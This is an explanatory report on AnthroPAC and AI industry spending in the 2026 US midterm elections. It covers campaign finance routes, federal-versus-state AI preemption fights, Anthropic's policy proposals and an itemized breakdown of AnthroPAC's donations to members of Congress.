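# AnthroPAC and AI industry spending in the 2026 US midterm elections

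## How can AI money legally enter a US election?

AnthroPAC is a political action committee (PAC), which raises money and spends it on elections. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, registered it on April 3, 2026 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the accounts of federal political committees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees would fund the committee voluntarily and it would give to candidates of both parties.

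AI companies, executives and investors put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state officials. Some of these donors want a single, light set of national rules for AI, while others, including Anthropic, want stronger duties on AI developers. The main vehicles were Leading the Future, a network of committees that favors light regulation; Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors safeguards and received $40 million from Anthropic; and a group of state committees funded by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The legal route each donor chose determined how much it could give, what the money could buy and whether the public would learn who had paid.

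Federal law distinguishes contributions from independent expenditures. A contribution goes to a candidate's campaign, which decides how to use it. An independent expenditure pays for a message that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate, and the spender must not consult any campaign or party about it. Congress limits contributions, but the courts have not let it limit independent expenditures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned in *Buckley v. Valeo* that spending not arranged with a candidate does not carry the danger of a corrupt bargain. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court allowed corporations to pay for independent expenditures from their own treasuries. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government has no anticorruption reason to cap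 donations to groups that make only independent expenditures. These groups became known as super PACs.

Corporations still may not give treasury money to federal candidates. A company that wants its name on a contribution needs its own PAC.

### Money that reaches candidates

An AI executive or engineer can give personal money directly to a candidate. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) limits these contributions to $3,500 per candidate per election. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) notes that the primary and the general election count separately, so one person may give a candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle. Campaigns report the names of donors who give more than $200.

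Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this route in October 2024, when he gave Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn $3,300 each, then the maximum, according to Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*. Both senators became central to the 2025 fight in Congress over a ban on state AI laws. Cruz pushed for the ban and Blackburn eventually opposed it, so the donations are weak evidence that Altman wanted anything more than access.

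A connected PAC pools personal contributions under a company's name. It is legally called a separate segregated fund because its money must be kept separate from the company's. Under the FEC's *Limits on contributions received by the SSF*, an employee may give the PAC up to $5,000 per calendar year, and the PAC itemizes donors who give more than $200 in that year. The company may ask only a restricted group for contributions, mainly its shareholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families. It may not add its own money to the PAC. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* also expressly prohibits the company from reimbursing employees for their contributions through bonuses or other means.

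However, the company may pay the committee's running costs. The FEC's *Day-to-day operations* lists office space, salaries and fundraising as examples, and says such payments have no dollar limit and need not be reported to the FEC. All the money employees give can therefore go to politics, while the size of the company's subsidy stays off the public record.

A new connected PAC may give a candidate $3,500 per election, the same as an individual. Once it gains "multicandidate" status, the limit rises to $5,000, as the FEC's *Limits on contributions made to candidates by the SSF* explains. Runoffs and special elections carry their own separate limits, and a candidate who loses the primary has no general-election allowance to fill. The FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)* sets three conditions for the status:

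- at least six months of registration with the FEC;
- contributions from more than 50 people;
- contributions, of any size, to five or more federal candidates.

AnthroPAC registered on April 3, so unless it had an older affiliated committee, it could not qualify as a multicandidate PAC before October 3, one month before the general election. Until then, it could give each candidate at most $3,500 per election. Qualifying raises that limit but lowers the amount a PAC may give a national party committee from $44,300 to $15,000 a year.

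These limits keep a connected PAC's role in any single race small. If 200 employees each gave the maximum, the PAC would raise $1 million a year. Even with multicandidate status, it could give any one candidate only $10,000 across a primary and a general election.

Individuals can also give to political parties, up to $310,100 per party in one year by Massoglia's count. The law used to cap what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates, at $63,600 in most House races. The Supreme Court struck down those caps by six votes to three on June 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, for the majority, relied on the limits that remain, including those on individual gifts and on earmarking money for a particular candidate. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that parties could now serve as alternative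 checkbooks for campaigns. Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) described the practical consequences as still unsettled.

### Money that pays for messages

A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors as prohibited donors. The contractor ban can apply to AI companies that sell directly to the government. In exchange for accepting unlimited contributions, a super PAC may not contribute to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

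Coordination has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. Under the three-part test in the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets separate conditions on who paid for it, what it contained and how the payer dealt with the campaign. It meets the third condition if, for example, the campaign requests it or takes a material part in choosing its audience or timing. Using the same consultant can also meet that condition if the consultant passes on the campaign's private plans, but using information from a public source generally does not. A super PAC can therefore build its advertising around the favored themes a candidate publishes on a website, as long as the campaign has not requested the advertisement. In a 2024 opinion, the FEC also let campaigns coordinate door-to-door canvassing with outside groups, which the Campaign Legal Center's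 *Updates and News* criticizes as an unlawful loophole.

Super PACs must disclose both their spending and their donors, but the spending becomes public sooner. Each advertisement must name the group that paid for it. Until the 20th day before an election, a committee has 48 hours to report independent expenditures that reach $10,000. After that, the deadline is 24 hours and the threshold is $1,000, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. Donors' names appear in the committee's next regular report, which can come after the vote.

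A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a social welfare nonprofit. Companies and individuals may give it any amount. It may do some campaign work as long as politics is not its primary activity, according to the IRS's *Political activity and social welfare*. It may also lobby without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. So it can lobby Congress for an AI bill, run ads about the issue, make some independent expenditures and give to a super PAC, but it cannot give to a federal candidate.

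The nonprofit's duty to report to the FEC depends on the kind of message it buys. According to the FEC's *Other filers*, it must report independent expenditures above $250 for a given election and "electioneering communications" above $10,000 in a year. Electioneering communications are broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that mention a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. An online advertisement that criticizes a candidate's record on AI without urging a vote can fall outside both categories. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, lists unregulated online spending among the ways groups and donors increasingly avoid disclosure.

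Donors to a 501(c)(4) generally stay anonymous. Since May 2020, these groups have had to report only the amounts of large contributions to the IRS, and they keep the donors' names in their own records in case the IRS examines them (Inside Political Law, *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits*, 2020). Critics call such spending dark money, and Massoglia reports that it reached a record $1.9 billion in the 2024 elections.

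Each state sets its own contribution limits for state races, and Virginia does not limit contributions to candidates. A political committee that works only on state races normally does not report to the FEC. It falls under section 527 of the tax code, and under the IRS's *Section 527 Political Organizations Revised Tax Filing Requirements*, it must notify the IRS within 24 hours of its creation and then report its contributions and expenditures. The IRS's *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns* exempts qualified state and local organizations from those later reports, which they file with a state agency instead. Donors' names are usually still public, but finding them all requires searching the records of the IRS and many states.

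The table sets the five routes side by side, with federal figures for 2025–26.

| Route | Who may pay | Limit on each gift | What the money may do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal gift to a candidate | An individual | $3,500 per election | Fund the candidate's campaign | Names of donors above $200 |
| Connected PAC | Mainly staff and shareholders; the company pays running costs only | $5,000 per person per year | Give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $5,000 with multicandidate status | Donors above $200 a year and gifts to candidates, but not the company's subsidy |
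| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other committees | None | Pay for independent expenditures; no gifts to federal candidates | Donors and spending, though a donor may be a nonprofit |
| 501(c)(4) | Individuals, companies, other groups | None | Lobby, advertise on issues, do some campaign work, fund super PACs | Some election advertising; generally no donors |
| State-level committee | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Support or oppose state candidates | Usually donors and spending, through the IRS or a state agency |

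### Where the donor's name disappears

Suppose an AI company gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which then gives $1 million to a super PAC. The company files nothing with the FEC. The nonprofit reports the amount on its tax return but keeps the company's name in its private files, so the public record doesn't identify the company as the donor.

The super PAC then reports receiving $1 million from the nonprofit. When it buys advertising, it reports the cost and the candidate concerned. A voter who looks up the group named in the advertisement can trace the money to the nonprofit, but not to the company unless someone has chosen to announce the original gift. If the company had given the money directly to the super PAC, the super PAC's reports would have named the company.

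Two rules limit this arrangement. The FEC bars anyone from making a contribution in another person's name, so a company may not use a nonprofit merely to pass money to a super PAC. The company may still support the nonprofit's general work and let it decide how to spend the money, and outsiders can rarely tell the two cases apart. The tax rule on primary activity also requires the nonprofit to do substantial work besides campaigning, so a group that existed only to forward the $1 million would risk its tax status.

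The first rule went largely unenforced in 2026. The FEC needs four commissioners to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions, and by Election Day it had only two. On December 7, Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the agency had lacked a quorum for 19 months and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was likely to confirm two new commissioners that evening. Staff had kept processing and publishing campaign reports, so figures for the 2026 races are publicly available. However, the lack of an FEC penalty against an AI-funded group is not evidence that the group followed the rules.

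### Why outside money goes to primaries

A candidate for Congress usually has to win two elections. In the primary, voters choose each party's nominee, and in the general election the nominees face each other. A few states use other systems. California, for instance, puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election, whatever their party.

Many districts lean so heavily toward one party that its primary usually decides who goes to Congress. In these safe seats, far fewer people vote in that primary than in the general election. If 80,000 people vote in the primary and 300,000 in the general election, $1 million from an outside group comes to $12.50 per primary voter and about $3.33 per general election voter. Candidates' own campaigns must raise money under the contribution limits, so to match that $1 million, a candidate would need 286 donors who each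 gave the full $3,500 for the primary.

Most people can rely on party labels in a general election, but primary candidates all share the same label, and several may be little known. Advertising can therefore shape opinion more in a primary, although a heavy outside campaign can also let its target accuse outsiders of trying to buy the seat. Because both parties have safe seats, a donor who wants allies in Congress regardless of which party controls it has reason to spend in both parties' primaries. Both of the large AI networks set up separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans.

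## What do the rival donors want AI law to say?

The donors disagree most about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has not passed a general law on AI model safety, so most rules written specifically for AI developers come from the states.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. The legislature first passed a stricter version. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to agree to weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, which brought the act closer to California's SB 53, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). SB 53 also relies on disclosure, and deals with disasters that kill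 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending.

### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026).

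The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three main steps:

- On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.
- On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
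- On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's would give way wherever it conflicts with federal regulation.

None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the FTC doesn't either. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. But after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, Colorado replaced its act in May with a narrower law based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

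In Congress, the main effort came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

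In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, a state could still demand a report within three days, but it could not allow 30. A federal ceiling would override the three-day rule too. The distinction is harder to apply when a state law differs from the federal one in several ways, because somebody must decide whether the state law is "more protective."

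As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the state AI laws. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that their leaders want an AI bill but that the White House may be unreceptive. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though a federal standard has become more likely.

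### What the networks have in common

According to Michigan Public, Leading the Future says its mission is to fight policies that hold back innovation, delay AI's benefits or help China take the lead in AI, and the politicians who back them. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, told CNBC that it wants a broad, consistent national framework. He denied that it opposes state laws as such, and pointed to its support for the final RAISE Act.

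By backing the signed version, the network accepted that a state may make developers publish their safeguards and report incidents. It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, in large part because he had pushed for the stricter version. So its quarrel with Bores was largely over how demanding the reporting rules should be and how large the penalties for violating them should be.

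Public First Action has fought preemption and is friendlier to state laws. But its leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. Both networks could therefore accept a national law that displaces some state laws. Carson wants strong federal protections in place first, while Vlasto emphasizes consistency and speed more. They also agree that children need protection online.

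"For" and "against" regulation are poor labels for this dispute because the rival donors' positions are partly similar. But two groups can both endorse a "national framework" and mean very different laws by it. Leading the Future's mission statement does not mention mandatory testing, chip exports or a government power to block a model, the points on which Anthropic asks for the most.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed in June on how much power outsiders should have over the release of AI models. OpenAI's plan provides for an outside evaluator who cannot stop a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the contrast sharp. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's main donors, but his donations do not make OpenAI's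 plan the network's programme.

Meta has concentrated on the states. Michigan Public reports that Meta funds super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google back another for California legislative races. While Congress is deadlocked, a company can influence the rules it faces without winning federal preemption, by helping elect the state legislators who write them.

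### Anthropic's programme

In June, Anthropic (2026) set out its demands in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposed duties would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results, a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months. They would also report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models would review the risk report and publish any disagreement. Fines would increase with repeated violations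 and the company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic was less definite about blocking a dangerous model, and offered lawmakers a range of options. In one, an agency could forbid further releases if a developer skipped the required evaluation, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

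Under the June framework, Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace state law only on the specific subjects it covers, and compliance should not protect a company from state lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year freeze but accepted that a national transparency standard could later replace state disclosure rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

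When Anthropic (2026) announced its second gift to Public First Action in July, it also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It called for action against "distillation attacks" too, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission.

Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and control over the general pace of development. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, and that Jensen Huang, head of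 the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year.

Between the June framework and the November essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), but that is only partly right. The table compares the framework and the bill with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, using information from Stanciuc (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026) and Hashim (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

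| Issue | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI safety laws | Give way only to federal rules at least as strong as the framework | No new duties on developers in three areas | Laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 give way |
| Outside evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing to be explored | Standards and licensing | Certify themselves; the laboratory may pay them |
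| Blocking a model | Several options, through an agency or a court | States may still suspend a model | Only the Commerce Department may act, and it must persuade a federal court |
| Child-safety laws | Remain with the states | Remain with the states | Remain with the states |

The October draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above California's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer and its users, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

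The court requirement comes from the framework's list of options. But the draft would also have overridden state laws without meeting the framework's test, since it left out the licensing and independent funding that Anthropic had suggested in June. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

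### One rulebook or fifty?

A developer usually offers the same model in every state. If fifty legislatures set different tests, deadlines and definitions, it must either follow all of them or withhold the model from some states. A large laboratory can hire lawyers to manage this, but a start-up may not be able to. The strictest large state could also set policy for Americans who never voted for its legislators. State lawmakers introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, by The Next Web's count, and the industry argues that the resulting delay would give China an advantage. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that state laws are already "hurting innovation."

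This argument is strongest where state rules conflict or reach thousands of small companies. It is weaker against the laws on catastrophic risk, which apply to a handful of very large developers. Hochul's changes also brought the two best-known of these laws closer together. A duty to publish a safety plan and report accidents is unlikely to slow a developer enough to decide a race with China. And most of the thousand bills will never become law.

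Supporters of state AI laws point out that no federal rules exist to replace them. The proposed 2025 freeze would have removed state protections for a decade without creating national safety rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, described a bipartisan dislike of "preempting with nothing." State laws also give developers a reason to negotiate. Once Congress has removed those laws, a company that prefers few rules can simply oppose the next federal bill. Even a reasonable federal standard could quickly become outdated if it stopped states from responding to new dangers.

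A federal floor, which states could exceed, would answer this objection but give up much of the uniformity that Leading the Future wants. A strong federal standard that states could not exceed would keep that uniformity, and both Carson and Anthropic have said they could accept preemption on those terms. But Congress would first have to agree on the standard.

### Who benefits from the rules?

Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping regulation to serve itself instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises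 the possibility that the leading laboratories want rules in order to block new competitors. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) calls "capture" the wrong word, because big companies don't need to capture rules they originated.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic already publishes much of what it wants the law to require, so it would spend less to comply than a rival starting from nothing. Limits on chip exports and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's fears may be genuine but observes that Anthropic was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to go public.

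The size thresholds are Anthropic's best reply. A start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations under the June framework, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to meet all of them. But a well-funded newcomer could cross the $1 billion research threshold before it earned much money. Karpf also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. Their support makes it harder to believe that the plan was designed to hurt Anthropic's largest American rivals, though the leading companies could still share an interest in keeping others out.

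Sacks also argues that a laboratory that wants to slow down can do so without permission from Washington, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Anthropic has done a little of this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, which is a good reason to want a rule that binds everybody.

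Safety advocates make nearly the opposite charge. Hashim thought the October draft looked like a win for business interests over safety, and he quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against the industry. Anthropic's draft made it very difficult to block a model, which is odd if the company wanted heavy rules purely to crush competitors. But Anthropic would still benefit from a light federal law that it already mostly obeys and that removes stricter state laws. The draft is better evidence of self-interest than the June framework is.

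Leading the Future's largest backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. They would gain financially from lower penalties, fewer reporting duties and less exposure to lawsuits. The network's support for the RAISE Act fits that motive, because it came after Hochul had reduced the law's penalties and reporting duties.

Yet the record also fits the network's stated concern about inconsistent rules, since the same changes brought New York closer to California. Investors in many young companies have good reason to worry about the cost of complying with dozens of laws, even if relief would make them richer. Avoiding liability is also a narrower aim than avoiding regulation. A national standard could leave ordinary state lawsuits in place, as Anthropic's framework recommends, and still give the donors consistent rules. Their position on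 keeping those lawsuits would be better evidence of what they want than their support for a "national framework."

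## What is AnthroPAC, and whom has it paid?

AnthroPAC is Anthropic's connected PAC (FEC number C00946111). Allison Rossi, Anthropic's treasurer, signed its April 3, 2026, registration form, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026) reports that a board with members from both parties oversees the committee.

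The FEC's registration form has a separate box for "Lobbyist/Registrant" PACs, meaning those set up or controlled by lobbyists or by organizations registered to lobby. AnthroPAC, which donates to congressional campaigns, belongs in this category because Anthropic runs it and also lobbies Congress under its own name.

People who search the FEC's website for AnthroPAC may also find "AnthropPAC," with an extra "p," which registered three days later. AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) includes the message "Please don't make the machines that kill us all" and lists no connected company.

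### A launch during a fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic started the committee when its relations with the Trump administration were very poor. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The two sides then fell out because Anthropic wanted to rule out the military's use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted no such restrictions.

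President Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. On February 27, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, labeled the company a "supply chain risk." Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, and late that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label. The Justice Department gave notice of its appeal on April 2, the day before AnthroPAC registered.

The dispute gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want support in Congress, especially from Republicans, but it may not be why the company formed AnthroPAC. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already had similar PACs, and a company of Anthropic's size would probably have formed one anyway. Several Trump allies, including David Sacks and former administration official Katie Miller, doubted that AnthroPAC would support both parties. The Hill attributed such doubts to Anthropic's rocky relationship with the administration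 and to past donations to Democrats.

Each employee may give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, as The Hill and Bloomberg Government reported, and AnthroPAC's managers then decide which candidates to support. In early coverage, the Washington Examiner mistakenly wrote that employees could donate up to $5,000 "per candidate" for the 2026 election cycle. The two limits are easy to confuse because an established PAC's limit for each candidate is also $5,000.

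### What employees gave

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669 by October 14, leaving $82,268, according to *AnthroPAC* (2026), part of an election-spending tracker run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. These totals may grow when the committee files its post-election report, which is due on December 3 and covers the last weeks of the campaign.

Transformer's *Anthropic*, the tracker's page on the company's staff, shows 51 people who each gave the full $5,000. Their combined $255,000 is more than 60 percent of what AnthroPAC raised. Most of them are technical staff, but they also include two of the company's co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. Another two dozen people, including co-founder Jared Kaplan and several lobbyists, each gave $2,080 in five payments, a rate that would reach about $5,000 in a year.

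Almost all of AnthroPAC's spending went to candidates ($198,250) and other committees ($123,500). Together these contributions come to within $100 of its reported spending, leaving almost nothing for rent and salaries, which the company may pay.

### Which parties and politicians it supported

The tracker lists gifts to 81 candidates, 43 of them Republicans and 38 Democrats. Adding up the individual entries confirms the total of $198,250 and gives the split shown in the first row of the table.

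| Recipients | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $104,000 | $94,250 |
| National party committees for House and Senate races | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Committees tied to groups of members in Congress | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Committees named for Representatives Vince Fong and Laurel Lee | $10,500 | – |
| Total | $149,500 | $149,250 |

The table leaves out $23,000 that AnthroPAC gave to eight smaller committees. Most of these appear to be leadership PACs, which politicians run to help their allies. Even if all eight belonged to one party, that party would have received about 54 percent of the money.

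AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that work to elect Republicans and Democrats to the House and Senate. The House Republican committee received its check on June 29, both Senate committees on August 6, and the House Democratic committee on September 25. As a new PAC, AnthroPAC could have given each committee more. It may have kept to the lower $15,000 limit for multicandidate PACs because it expected to qualify as one in the autumn.

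The candidate limit also explains why so many candidates received the same total. Twenty-five received exactly $3,500, the most AnthroPAC could give a candidate for one election before it qualified. Several of these totals combine two smaller gifts, so not all 25 received the maximum for a single election. Most of the other candidates received between $1,000 and $2,500.

James Risch, an Idaho Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, is the exception. He received $7,500, $500 more than the lower limit allows for a primary and a general election combined. Either AnthroPAC gave him part of the money in October, after it qualified for the higher limit, or his campaign had to return the excess.

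At least 80 of the 81 recipients already held seats in Congress. The possible exception is "Mike Rogers," because two Republicans with that name ran in 2026. One is the Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, and the other is a former congressman who ran for the Senate in Michigan. The Alabama congressman is the more likely recipient, given who else is on the list.

Several recipients were party leaders, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer; Tom Emmer and Katherine Clark, the House whips, who round up votes for their parties; and Lisa McClain and Pete Aguilar, who chaired the two parties' groups in the House. But AnthroPAC gave nothing to the campaigns of Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries or Senate majority leader John Thune.

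Committee posts explain the list better. Excluding Rogers, 13 recipients were the senior Republican or Democrat on a committee for technology, defense, intelligence or foreign affairs. In the House, AnthroPAC supported both the chair and the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees. It also supported both leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner. At least a dozen recipients sat on House Energy and Commerce, which handles most bills on consumer technology and would have a large say in any preemption law. Seven sat on the Senate Commerce Committee, its nearest equivalent.

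### Access or agreement?

A company might give to politicians because they already support its policies, or because it wants access to them. AnthroPAC's money did not go mainly to people who defended state AI laws, as we would expect if it were rewarding opposition to preemption.

AnthroPAC gave $3,500 to Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, even though Anthropic opposed the 2025 freeze on state AI laws that his committee put into the House bill. It gave the same amount to Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who helped lead the effort to remove the freeze in the Senate.

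Jay Obernolte, the main Republican author of the 2026 preemption bills, also received $3,500. So did Ted Lieu, a Democratic critic of preemption without federal rules. Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the FRONTIER Act, received nothing. The gift to Obernolte could still reflect some agreement on policy, because Anthropic accepts preemption in exchange for strong federal duties and his June draft included audits of the largest developers. Agreement is a less plausible explanation for the gifts to Guthrie and to Emmer, a senior member of a House Republican leadership that wants to override state laws. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, told CNBC that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do."

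Every senator on AnthroPAC's list voted to remove the freeze, but the vote was 99–1, so it doesn't distinguish them from other senators.

AnthroPAC's support for three Republicans who sponsored bills on chip exports is better evidence that policy mattered, because Anthropic wants tighter chip controls. Cotton and Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced versions of the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop advanced chips from reaching China. Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. However, Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and Huizenga sits on House Foreign Affairs, so a company seeking access would have had reason to support both whatever their views.

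The election calendar offers clearer evidence that AnthroPAC was seeking access to lawmakers. The PAC gave to 29 senators, 18 of whom were not up for election in 2026. Bernie Moreno, Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester, who all sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, each received $3,500, although none of them faces voters again until 2030. A donor trying to change who won in November would have given to close races. The gifts make more sense as an attempt to build relationships with people who would be writing laws in 2027, whoever won.

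Some of Anthropic's lobbyists already had such relationships. According to the lobbying database Legilist, Benjamin Merkel was Senator Patty Murray's legislative director and then worked in the Biden White House, and Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to Representative Derek Tran until January 2026. AnthroPAC gave Murray $3,500 and Tran $1,500. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, and later to a Representative Lee, probably Laurel Lee of Florida. AnthroPAC gave $3,500 to a fundraising committee for Laurel Lee.

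Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, roughly 11 times what AnthroPAC had spent by mid-October. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

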